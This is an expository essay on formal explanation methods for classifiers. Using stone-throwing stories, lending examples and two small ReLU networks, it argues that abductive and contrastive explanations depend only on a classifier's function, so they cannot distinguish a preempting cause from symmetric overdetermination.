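# Why prime-implicant explanations cannot distinguish preemption from symmetric overdetermination

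## Two ways a decision can have more than one sufficient cause

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", or scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". One family of methods explains a single decision by giving a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant, and the explanation is called an abductive explanation, a sufficient reason or a prime-implicant explanation. Actual causation is a separate, older subject, studied by philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, about what caused a particular outcome rather than what tends to cause outcomes of that sort. The two subjects meet when two factors were behind a decision and either would have been enough. Both may have caused the decision, or one may have caused it and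 prevented the other from having any effect.

### Two children and a bottle

Philosophers usually illustrate such cases with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a bottle. Neither child ever misses, and one stone is enough to shatter the bottle. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock 2021), a survey of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, includes several versions of the story with a window in place of the bottle, two of which are relevant here.

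In one version, both children throw and the stones hit at the same instant. This is symmetric overdetermination, in which two factors are each sufficient for the outcome, both act, and neither blocks the other.

In the other version, both children are ready to throw, and Billy decides to let Suzy go first. Suzy throws and the bottle shatters. Billy doesn't throw, but he would have if Suzy hadn't. This is preemption, where one factor produces the outcome and stops a second, which would have sufficed, from acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a similar case, in which two assassins aim at a dictator and one holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger.

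Billy's holding back is an example of early preemption, because the second process stops before the outcome occurs. In the best-known stone story, both children throw, Suzy's stone arrives first, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle used to be. Philosophers call this late preemption, because the shattering itself cuts Billy's process short. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis (2000) preferred the names "early cutting" and "late cutting", which are clearer but have not replaced the old ones. In a classifier that passes signals only forwards, the output cannot interrupt a process that is still under way, so "preemption" from here on means the early kind.

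### The but-for test

The obvious test for causation is what lawyers call the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if and only if the outcome would not have happened without the act. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, which decide who must pay for an injury. When Suzy is the only one who throws a rock at the bottle and it shatters, the test correctly identifies her throw as a cause.

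When Billy joins Suzy, the two factors are Suzy's readiness to throw and Billy's. In the first case, both stones hit together, and either would have shattered the bottle alone. In the second, Suzy throws and Billy holds back, but he would have thrown if Suzy had been absent. Suzy would have thrown exactly as she did without Billy. In both cases, removing either child alone would not have saved the bottle, so the but-for test implies that neither child's readiness to throw caused the shattering. This is absurd, because the bottle would be whole if both had stayed at home.

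According to Hitchcock, writers on causation have known about this failure since at least 1925. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) finds it hard to see how the test could be wrong when it identifies something as a cause; the problem is that it identifies too few causes. For example, if Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison, both are causes of his death, though neither dose was necessary.

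People judge the two stories differently, although the test does not distinguish them. Hitchcock reports that when both stones hit together, most people say both throws caused the shattering. When Billy holds back, they say Suzy's throw did. The first judgement is less secure. David Lewis, whose theory of causation shaped much of this debate, thought that symmetric cases produce no clear judgements and so make poor tests of a theory, and some would call the two throws parts of one joint cause. That dispute is about how broadly to use the word "cause". It does not affect whether Billy threw, which is a matter of fact.

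### Same answers, different procedures

Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has defaulted on an earlier loan or who earns too little. One clerk checks for a default first and, on finding one, refuses the applicant without checking their income. A second clerk always checks both and refuses if either is bad. The two clerks will always reach the same decision about an applicant. But if an applicant has both a past default and a low income, both facts contribute to the second clerk's refusal, while only the default contributes to the first clerk's. The low income would have been enough for the first clerk to refuse if the applicant had never defaulted.

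The clerks share a function, which pairs every possible input with an output, but they differ in their computation, the steps that lead from input to output. The same is true of the two stone stories. The rows below compare the stories for each combination of who is ready to throw.

| Suzy ready | Billy ready | Does Billy throw, if neither child defers? | Does Billy throw, if Billy defers to Suzy? | Bottle shatters (either way) |
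|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |

The last column gives the function, "Suzy or Billy", which holds for both stories. The stories differ in one cell, which describes something that happened on the way to the outcome.

Real systems do reach familiar answers in unexpected ways. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama language models use ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, which wrap around like the hours on a clock. Someone who saw only the correct answers could as easily have guessed that the model counts around the cycle.

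### Structural causal models

The usual notation for describing the steps precisely is the structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations that specify how their values depend on one another. Halpern and Hitchcock compare the equals sign to assignment in a programming language, since the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. Variables whose values come from outside the model are called exogenous, and the rest are endogenous.

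Write *S* and *B* for Suzy's and Billy's being ready, *ST* and *BT* for their throwing, and *BS* for the bottle's shattering, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. (Hitchcock's own models are leaner, and leave out *S* and *B*; putting them in lets one ask about Billy on the same terms as Suzy.) If neither child defers, the equations are:

- *ST* = *S*
- *BT* = *B*
- *BS* = *ST* or *BT*

If Billy defers to Suzy, only the middle line changes:

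- *ST* = *S*
- *BT* = *B* and not *ST*
- *BS* = *ST* or *BT*

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting *ST* to 0 therefore does not make Suzy any less ready to throw, because the effects of an intervention run only downstream. Lewis pictured such a change as a small miracle, which is roughly right, since Suzy still intends to throw but does not.

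After changing one variable, one can either recompute the later variables, letting them respond to the change, or freeze some of them at their values in the original run. Suppose both children are ready and Billy defers, so that in the original run *ST* = 1, *BT* = 0 and *BS* = 1. If *ST* is set to 0 and the later variables are recomputed, Billy's equation gives *BT* = 1 and the bottle still shatters. This is the but-for test, which gives the unhelpful answer that the shattering did not depend on Suzy's throw. If *BT* is instead frozen at 0, nobody throws and the bottle survives. According to Hitchcock, Suzy's throw influences the bottle along two paths, one direct and one through Billy, and freezing *BT* leaves only the direct path.

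If neither child defers and Suzy's throw is removed, Billy's throw stays at 1 whether one freezes it at its original value or recomputes it, so the bottle shatters both times. Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, point out the same contrast for late preemption. With Billy's miss held fixed, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, but there is no such dependence when both stones hit.

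Freezing does create a strange scenario in which Billy is ready and willing to throw and Suzy has not thrown, yet Billy does not throw. No ordinary run of the equations produces that combination. Beckers and Vennekens object on related grounds to definitions of causation that rely on freezing, because such definitions ignore why Billy's stone missed. Their objection concerns what should count as a cause, and the calculation still gives different results for the two stories.

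The arithmetic does need *BT* to be in the model, though. Without the two throws, each story reduces to a single equation, *BS* = *S* or *B*. *Causes and Explanations*, the paper in which Joseph Halpern and Pearl set out their definition of actual cause, made the corresponding point about late preemption, where a model with only the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish stones that hit together from a stone that hits first. Halpern and Hitchcock draw the general lesson that anyone who wants to argue that one candidate preempted another needs a variable whose value depends on which of them was really the cause. In court, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered the body.

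### Reading a neural network as a causal model

A neural network is a classifier or other program made of many small numerical units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input and the last gives the output. The units in between are called hidden units, which means only that they are neither input nor output. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

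*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of a small network in which one hidden unit computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Both units are 0 when the two inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. Together, the units encode whether the inputs are equal, and later units can use that information.

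Each of those formulas is a structural equation. The inputs are the exogenous variables, the hidden units and the output are the endogenous ones, and the weights and fixed functions define the equations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this a standard framing, and *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) sets up simple layered networks in the same way. The input determines every other value in the model. The model also allows interventions, which according to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) include setting a neuron to zero and replacing its value with the one it had on a different input.

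Causal models are easier to establish for networks than for shattered bottles or forest fires. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, observes that disagreements about causes often reduce to disagreements about the causal model. For a network, much of that disagreement disappears, because anyone with the file can read the equations. Geiger and colleagues imagine a science of the mind with unlimited power to record and alter brain activity, and remark that researchers on artificial networks already have this power, within the limits of their computing budget. They can run a network on the same input a thousand times and alter a different unit on each run, whereas nobody can replay the breaking of a bottle with Suzy removed.

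Access to a circuit's internal variables can reveal differences that its input-output behavior does not. Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits that take four binary inputs. One compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then checks whether the two comparisons agree. The other also compares the first pair, but its output copies a separate variable that computes the whole answer directly from all four inputs. The circuits give the same output on all sixteen possible inputs. However, flipping the result of the first comparison while holding the inputs fixed changes only the first circuit's output, because the second circuit's output doesn't depend on that comparison.

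Knowing every equation is not enough to determine what caused a given decision. The equation *BS* = *ST* or *BT* does not specify who threw, and Hitchcock stresses that even when all the values are known, one still needs a definition of actual cause to identify the causes.

Most people who want a decision explained get an explanation in terms of the input, not the equations of the hidden units. The explanation may be abductive or contrastive. A contrastive explanation gives a smallest set of features that can change the decision if they are changed while the rest stay as they are. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) warn that counterfactual explanations, a popular relative of the contrastive kind, rest on but-for reasoning and so miss both overdetermination and preemption. Abductive and contrastive explanations have an advantage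 over the bare but-for test because they involve sets of features, not only one feature at a time. Suppose a network refused the applicant with the past default and the low income, and someone has computed every abductive and every contrastive explanation of the refusal. Can we tell from these explanations whether both facts caused the refusal or one preempted the other?

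## How to compute abductive and contrastive explanations

Computing explanations of the loan refusal requires exact definitions. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced abductive explanations as "prime-implicant explanations". They observed that any yes-or-no classifier specifies a function from features to decisions, which describes its behaviour "independently of how the classifier is implemented". They converted each of their classifiers, which computed probabilities, into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and always gives the same answer as the original classifier. After that, they used only the flowchart.

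Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) builds a wider theory on prime-implicant explanations and renames them sufficient reasons. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines contrastive explanations in a matching way and proves how they are connected to abductive ones.

### Definitions

A classifier *f* takes *n* features. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it may take, and an input *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) consists of one value from each domain. The decision to explain is *c* = *f*(*x*).

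These definitions apply when every feature and the output are either 0 or 1. A term is a list of conditions, such as "*A* = 1 and *B* = 1", with at most one condition per feature. A term is an implicant of *f* if *f* outputs 1 on every input that meets the conditions. An implicant is prime if dropping any one of its conditions would leave a term that is not an implicant. An abductive explanation of *f*(*x*) is a prime implicant of *f*, or of "not *f*" if the output is 0, whose conditions *x* meets.

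The same idea works for features with many values if one speaks of sets of features:

- A set *S* is sufficient for the decision if *f*(*y*) = *c* for every input *y* that agrees with *x* on all of *S*. It is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and none of its proper subsets is.
- A set *T* can change the decision if *f*(*y*) ≠ *c* for some input *y* that agrees with *x* everywhere outside *T*. It is a contrastive explanation if it can change the decision and none of its proper subsets can.

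"Smallest" here means only that no feature in the set can be left out. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) calls such a set minimal and reserves "minimum" for one with the fewest features. A decision can have one minimal explanation with two features and another with only one.

Darwiche and Hirth's example is a university that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and also has good grades, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. His admission has two sufficient reasons: the exam with the earlier application, and the exam with the work experience. Good grades would also count towards admission, but they appear in neither reason because an explanation may cite only what is true of Greg.

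A smaller example will do for the rest of this section. Let *f* be "(*A* and *B*) or *C*", with all three features equal to 1, so that the decision is 1. There are eight sets of features to hold fixed:

| Held at 1 | Free to vary | Can the decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | *A*, *B*, *C* | yes, at (0,0,0) |
| *A* | *B*, *C* | yes, at (1,0,0) |
| *B* | *A*, *C* | yes, at (0,1,0) |
| *C* | *A*, *B* | no |
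| *A*, *B* | *C* | no |
| *A*, *C* | *B* | no |
| *B*, *C* | *A* | no |
| *A*, *B*, *C* | nothing | no |

In the rows marked "no", the first column lists the sufficient sets. The minimal ones, {*A*, *B*} and {*C*}, are the abductive explanations. In the rows marked "yes", the second column lists the sets that can change the decision. The minimal ones, {*A*, *C*} and {*B*, *C*}, are the contrastive explanations.

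### Each family determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of each set in the family. The sets {*C*} and {*A*, *B*} each hit both contrastive explanations, {*A*, *C*} and {*B*, *C*}, and are the abductive explanations. To hit both abductive explanations, a set needs *C* and either *A* or *B*, which gives back the contrastive explanations.

This always happens. Ignatiev and colleagues derived this result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which is about finding the faulty parts of a device, but it also has a short direct proof.

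A set of features *S* is sufficient for the decision exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. If *S* does not hit some contrastive explanation *T*, then changing only features in *T* can alter the decision while *S* stays fixed, so *S* is not sufficient. Conversely, if *S* is not sufficient, then changing features outside *S* can alter the decision. Some minimal group of those features can therefore alter it, and that group is a contrastive explanation that *S* does not hit. The abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets, so they are the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation.

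Likewise, changing the features in a set *T* can change the decision exactly when *T* shares a feature with every abductive explanation. If *T* shares no feature with some abductive explanation, that explanation's features stay fixed, so the decision cannot change. If changing *T* cannot change the decision, the features outside *T* are sufficient for it, so they contain an abductive explanation that shares no feature with *T*. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) uses a similar pair of lemmas for inputs with some values missing.

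For 0/1 features, abductive and contrastive explanations can also be seen algebraically as two ways of writing one formula. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or", which in the example is "(*A* and *B*) or *C*". Multiplying out the brackets gives "(*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*)", where each bracket lists a contrastive explanation. Darwiche and Ji (2022) show in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* that this holds in general.

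Anyone who has every abductive explanation of a decision can work out every contrastive one without consulting the classifier again. The list of contrastive explanations may be easier to read, but it adds no information. A feature appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one, as the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. A feature that can change the decision on its own appears in every abductive explanation.

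### The deletion algorithm

Writing out every set of features is hopeless for an image with 784 pixels, since there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. The standard algorithm, which Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, set out in a few lines, finds one abductive explanation with one question per feature:

1. Start with *S* containing every feature. This is sufficient, because it leaves nothing free.
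2. Take the next feature *i* and ask whether the decision could change if *i* were free, along with everything freed so far.
3. If it could not, remove *i* from *S* for good. If it could, keep *i*.
4. When every feature has had its turn, return *S*.

If we try to free the features of the example in the order *A*, *B*, *C*, we can free both *A* and *B* because *C* = 1 still guarantees the decision. Freeing *C* would leave nothing fixed, so *C* stays fixed and the answer is {*C*}. If we start with *C* instead, we can free it because *A* and *B* are still fixed and together guarantee the decision. We then can't free either *A* or *B*, so the answer is {*A*, *B*}.

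One pass is enough. If the algorithm kept a feature, removing it left an insufficient set. Later removals only make that set smaller, and any subset of an insufficient set is also insufficient.

Testing every feature separately and freeing all those that pass is unsound because, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out, two features may be irrelevant individually but critical together. In the example, either *A* or *C* can vary alone without changing the decision, but the decision flips if both become 0.

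One run of the algorithm gives one explanation, but a decision with two sufficient causes has more than one. The rest can be found using the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations. The search keeps a list of the contrastive explanations found so far and proposes a minimal hitting set, which is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from each explanation on the list. If a solver confirms that this set is sufficient for the decision, it is a new abductive explanation. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, and shrinking the set of features changed in it gives a new contrastive explanation for the list. The search ends when no untried minimal hitting set remains.

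Ignatiev and colleagues used duality to list every explanation of every instance in six public datasets. Their classifiers were made of many small decision trees. The average number of abductive explanations per instance ranged from 1.8 on a lending dataset to 59 on German credit data, so a single explanation of a credit decision may leave out dozens of others.

### What the solver reads and what it answers

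For a neural network, the question in step 2 goes to a solver or to a network verifier, a program built to prove statements about all inputs in a region. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues describe the usual encoding in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*. It contains the equation of every unit, the limits of every feature's domain, and the statement that the output is some class other than *c*. One then adds the values of the features in *S*. If these constraints cannot all hold at once, no input with those values can change the decision, so *S* is sufficient.

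Their example network has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ + *x*₃)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃)

The network's output layer chooses class 1 if *h*₁ is at least 4*h*₂, and class 2 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 3), *h*₁ is 5 and *h*₂ is 0, so the class is 1. If *x*₂ is freed first, the second unit becomes ReLU(*x*₂ − 4), which is 0 for every allowed *x*₂, so the class stays 1 and the explanation does not need *x*₂. Freeing *x*₁ as well would allow (0, 4, 3), where *h*₁ is 3 and 4*h*₂ is 4, so the class changes to 2. Freeing *x*₃ instead of *x*₁ would allow (1, 4, 0), which also changes the class to 2. The explanation is therefore {*x*₁, *x*₃}.

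This arithmetic used the weights, but whether some input with certain values gets a different class depends only on *f*. If we doubled the weights going into *h*₂ and compared *h*₁ with 2*h*₂ instead of 4*h*₂, the solver would receive different equations but return the same answers.

The network's weights can still affect which explanation is found first. De Palma and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, order the features using bounds they compute from the weights. This order determines whether the deletion algorithm finds {*C*} or {*A*, *B*}, but it doesn't change the complete families of explanations.

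### Domains and constraints

The feature domain affects the families of explanations. If the inputs of the small network are restricted to values between 0 and 3 and the weights stay the same, *x*₃ = 3 is enough by itself, because *x*₂ can no longer rise far enough to make *h*₂ positive. The abductive explanations at (1, 1, 3) are then {*x*₃} and {*x*₁, *x*₂}, instead of the three possible pairs under the wider domain.

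Most work on larger networks uses a far narrower domain. According to Bassan and colleagues, the classic setting lets free features take any value, while a more feasible version lets each one move only a small distance ε from its value in *x*. Such an explanation guarantees the decision only for nearby inputs. As ε shrinks, sufficient sets stay sufficient and smaller sets may become sufficient too. At ε = 0, even the empty set is sufficient. An explanation is therefore close to meaningless unless its domain is stated, because a short one can mean either that few features matter or that the chosen ε was small.

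Another difficulty is that some combinations of feature values never occur. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives the example of a pregnant man. If the solver is allowed to use impossible inputs as counterexamples, it will keep features in the explanation that make no difference to any real case.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, handle constraints on the inputs by explaining "constraint implies *f*" instead of *f*. That function outputs 1 on every impossible input, so impossible inputs can never count against a positive decision. Gorji and Rubin prove that each reason found without the constraint contains a reason found with it, so adding the constraint can shorten reasons but never lengthen them.

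Suppose that in the running example *A* never equals 1 unless *C* does. Then *A* = 1 guarantees the decision by itself, and the abductive explanations at (1,1,1) become {*A*} and {*C*}. Both are correct, but {*A*} could mislead anyone looking for causes, because *A* has no effect in the function without *B*. {*A*} qualifies only because *A* = 1 always occurs with *C* = 1, which is a fact about the population and not about the classifier.

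### What the guarantee is worth

The popular alternatives to these methods are heuristic. SHAP scores each feature's contribution to the output, using a simple approximation of the classifier near the input. Anchors looks for a set of features that nearly guarantees the decision, testing the set on random samples. Both take little compute and run on models that no verifier can handle. But a sample can miss the one combination of feature values that reverses the decision, and Bassan and colleagues found that most of the sets they checked from heuristic methods were not sufficient.

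Ignatiev and colleagues compared SHAP with contrastive explanations on a classifier that separates genuine handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For each of 100 images, they pooled the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 pixels on average, and took the same number of SHAP's top-scoring pixels. The two sets overlapped by 40%, well above the 8% or so expected by chance, but more than half of SHAP's top pixels were not in any of those contrastive explanations.

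The contrastive explanations were also easier to interpret. SHAP highlighted pixels at the edge of the image without indicating why. Many of these pixels were contrastive explanations of size one, meaning that changing that pixel alone could reverse the classification. The program that made the fake digits tended to leave a few grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had learned to detect them.

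Unlike a SHAP score, the extra computation supports a statement with no exceptions inside the chosen domain. For a loan refusal, "no change to your other details would have altered this" is then literally true, and an auditor can check it.

### How far verifiers scale

Each query to the verifier is NP-complete, so every known method can take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. The deletion algorithm makes one such query per feature. In practice, verifiers have a time limit, and when one times out on a feature, the cautious choice is to keep that feature. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features.

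De Palma and Urban's largest network classifies handwritten digits with about 230,000 ReLU units and 17 million weights. With a limit of 60 seconds per question, the standard procedure took nearly four hours per image and kept an average of 452 of the 784 pixels. It kept all of them because the verifier ran out of time without finding a counterexample.

Their remedy is to put timed-out features in a separate group of unknowns and let these vary in all later questions, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same network, the new procedure took about 74 minutes per image. Of the pixels it kept, 207 had a counterexample and 249 were unknowns. Fixing both groups still guarantees the decision. With the standard definition and a smaller ε, their method took 21 seconds per image on a network with 20 hidden units.

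Other methods give up exactness to gain speed. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike and explain the smaller network. They merge the neurons so that any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. Boumazouza and colleagues quickly compute bounds on how much a whole batch of features could shift the output, which lets them free many features at once while accounting for their joint effects. On one traffic-sign network, their explanations averaged 322 features and took 7 seconds, compared with 338 features and 185 seconds for VeriX+, the best earlier method. They also explained the outputs of a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, and believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. Both shortcuts preserve sufficiency, but a set that is minimal for the merged network or under the bounds may not be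 minimal for the original network.

These approximations create a small exception to the claim that the answers depend only on *f*. If two networks compute the same function with different weights, the verifier may time out on different features or produce looser bounds in different places, and so return different sets. These differences reflect how hard each network is to analyse, and they would disappear if the verifier always finished. They are not evidence about what caused a decision. Language models, with billions of weights, are far larger than the networks in these experiments.

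### When no sufficient explanation exists

Darwiche and Hirth proved that, with a fixed list of features, every decision has at least one abductive explanation. The full set of features is always sufficient, so the deletion algorithm can start from there. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee can fail for texts and molecules, which vary in size and whose explanations are parts of the input, such as a phrase or a group of atoms.

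A review that reads only "great" is positive, but the longer review "not great" contains it and is negative. So even the full text of the first review does not guarantee its label. Weinbauer and colleagues call an input like "great" a co-bound, and prove that a method giving a sufficient explanation for every input exists if and only if there are no co-bounds.

The problem remains when the guarantee is only probabilistic. Suppose 40% of all inputs contain a certain input, and half of those have a different label from it. All of the 40% also contain every part of that input, including any part chosen as an explanation. At least 20% of all inputs are therefore counterexamples to any explanation, so no explanation can be right more than 80% of the time.

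Nine of the ten datasets examined contain co-bounds. In a set of film-review phrases, 21% of the entries are co-bounds, partly because the set includes both sentences and fragments of them. In a dataset of enzymes, only 2.2% of the entries are co-bounds, but removing the conflicts would require relabelling 82% of the entries.

The theorem does not affect classifiers with a fixed number of inputs. In these classifiers, no complete input can be part of another, so there are no co-bounds. For example, if a network always takes the same two features, every decision has an abductive explanation.

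## Why two networks with the same function get the same explanations

The Old Boys' Club Bank, an imaginary lender, checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man. It refuses everyone else outright. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, write its procedure in three lines:

- *check* = the applicant is a man
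- *check failed* = *check* and bad credit
- *loan* = the applicant is a man, and not *check failed*

Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies for a loan and the bank refuses her. Nobody looked at her credit record, so her gender alone caused the refusal and preempted her bad credit.

Now suppose that a rival, the Thorough Bank, looks up everybody's credit and refuses anyone who is a woman or has bad credit. It refuses Alice both because she is a woman and because she has bad credit, so her refusal is a case of symmetric overdetermination.

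Both banks refuse all women and all men with bad credit, and no one else. Alice is a woman with bad credit, and either fact alone guarantees refusal, so the abductive explanations of her refusal at both banks are {gender} and {credit}. She would get the loan only if both facts changed, so the one contrastive explanation at both banks is {gender, credit}.

The difficulty arises when two sufficient facts hold at once, which isn't the case for Bob. He has bad credit, both banks look at his record and refuse him because of it, and his only explanation of either kind is {credit}.

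### Two networks that differ in one weight

A very small neural network can play the part of either bank. Let *A* = 1 mean that the applicant is a woman, *B* = 1 that the applicant has bad credit, and an output of 1 that the bank refuses. The network has two hidden units and an output *o*, which uses one more ReLU:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*A*)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*B* − *w*·*h*₁)
- *o* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂)

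The last line adds the two hidden units and caps the sum at 1. The weight *w* sets how strongly *h*₁ inhibits *h*₂. In the symmetric network, *w* = 0, so *h*₁ has no effect on *h*₂, which copies *B*. This network works like the Thorough Bank. In the preempting network, *w* = 1, so an active *h*₁ cancels *B*, and *h*₂ fires only for a man with bad credit, just as *check failed* does at the Old Boys' Club Bank.

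| *A* | *B* | *h*₁ (both) | *h*₂, symmetric | *h*₂, preempting | *h*₁ + *h*₂, symmetric | *h*₁ + *h*₂, preempting | *o* (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The networks differ in one hidden unit on one input. At (1,1), *h*₂ is 1 in the symmetric network and 0 in the preempting one. The sums are then 2 and 1, and the cap turns both into 1.

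Pairs like this are familiar in the philosophy of causation. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) describes software for neuron diagrams, the graphs of firing and non-firing nodes that philosophers draw for such cases. In its example, a general and a major both shout "charge!" and a private charges. In one graph, either order can make the private charge. In the other, the general's order inhibits an added node for the major's effective order, so the graph has the same wiring as the preempting network. The software produces the same input-output table for both graphs, but its causal analysis identifies either order as the cause in the first and only the general's in the second.

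Walkingshaw and Erwig added the inhibiting link because they already thought the general was to blame, and they say that fitting a model to a verdict this way is common in research on causation. It is harder to do this with a neural network, because *w* is a number stored in a file.

The explanations are the same for both networks, on every input:

| Input | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
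|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | {*A*, *B*} | {*A*}, {*B*} |
| (1,0) | 1 | {*A*} | {*A*} |
| (0,1) | 1 | {*B*} | {*B*} |
| (1,1) | 1 | {*A*}, {*B*} | {*A*, *B*} |

*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) uses the same OR function as an example and also finds two abductive explanations when both features are 1.

### The proposition and its proof

Suppose two networks have the same domain *D* and compute functions *f* and *f*′ with *f*(*y*) = *f*′(*y*) for every input *y* in *D*. If the result of an explanation method depends only on *D*, the function's values on *D* and the input *x*, then the method gives the same result for both networks at every *x*.

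By assumption, the result is some *G*(*f*, *x*, *D*). Since *f* and *f*′ are the same function on *D*, *G*(*f*, *x*, *D*) = *G*(*f*′, *x*, *D*).

So the proposition is close to trivial, and the remaining task is to check which methods satisfy its assumption. Abductive and contrastive explanations do, because their definitions don't involve weights or hidden units. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) goes further and defines a classifier as a set of features, a feature space, a set of classes and a function. Under that definition, the two OR networks are the same classifier.

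Processing the explanations further can't distinguish the two networks either. A program that read every explanation of every input and printed "preemption" or "overdetermination" would receive the same explanations for both networks, so it would print the same word for both and be wrong about one of them.

One might suspect that the OR pair is a freak. But when the features are 0 or 1, there is a similar pair for every decision with more than one abductive explanation. Take a decision of 1 (for a decision of 0, swap the labels). Write the function as its prime implicants joined by "or", and give each implicant a unit *p*ᵢ that is 1 when the input meets the implicant's conditions. To get a symmetric network, add up these units and cap the sum at 1. To get a preempting one, put the implicants in any order and insert units

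*h*ᵢ = ReLU(*p*ᵢ − *h*₁ − … − *h*ᵢ₋₁)

before adding up. The first implicant that the input meets now switches on its unit, and that unit silences all the later ones. Both networks output 1 exactly when the input meets at least one implicant. On the decision in question, two or more units feed the output of the symmetric network, and only one feeds the output of the preempting network.

The problem arises with a single network, even if an auditor never meets two with exactly the same function. The network's explanations would have been the same if it had been built the other way, so they give the auditor no reason to prefer either account of what happened inside.

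He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove a related result for noisy systems. They compare a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, with a chain that passes signals only forwards. At the moment of response, the two have the same probability of each output for each input, so setting the input and reading the output gives no evidence about which system is which, however many trials one runs. Integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a single whole, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which system is which after about 17 trials. The OR networks have no noise, so reading *h*₂ once on the input (1,1) is enough to tell them apart.

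Ordinary training also produces networks that reach the same answers through different mechanisms. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones in a binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which hidden units carried the answer, the researchers swapped in values from a different sequence and counted how often the output followed the swap. The smallest set that worked at least 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

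### Scores and counterfactuals computed from the function

The proposition covers much more than the two logical kinds of explanation, including Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. If we switch the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders. For the OR function with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the first feature switched changes the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each feature goes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2 in both networks. Urbaniak and colleagues likewise report that SHAP tends to divide the responsibility for Alice's refusal about evenly between gender and credit. This split is a fair description of the Thorough Bank but not of the Old Boys' Club Bank.

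Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the decision, also depend only on *f*. One type lists the nearest inputs with a different outcome. For (1,1), the only such input is (0,0), which is two changes away. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva propose another type, which names some features to change and others to keep, so that the new decision holds whatever values the remaining features take. For the function "(*A* and *B*) or *C*" at (1,0,0), changing *B* to 1 and keeping *A* at 1 guarantees the new decision for either value of *C*. This is more informative than a contrastive explanation, but the extra information is still about *f*.

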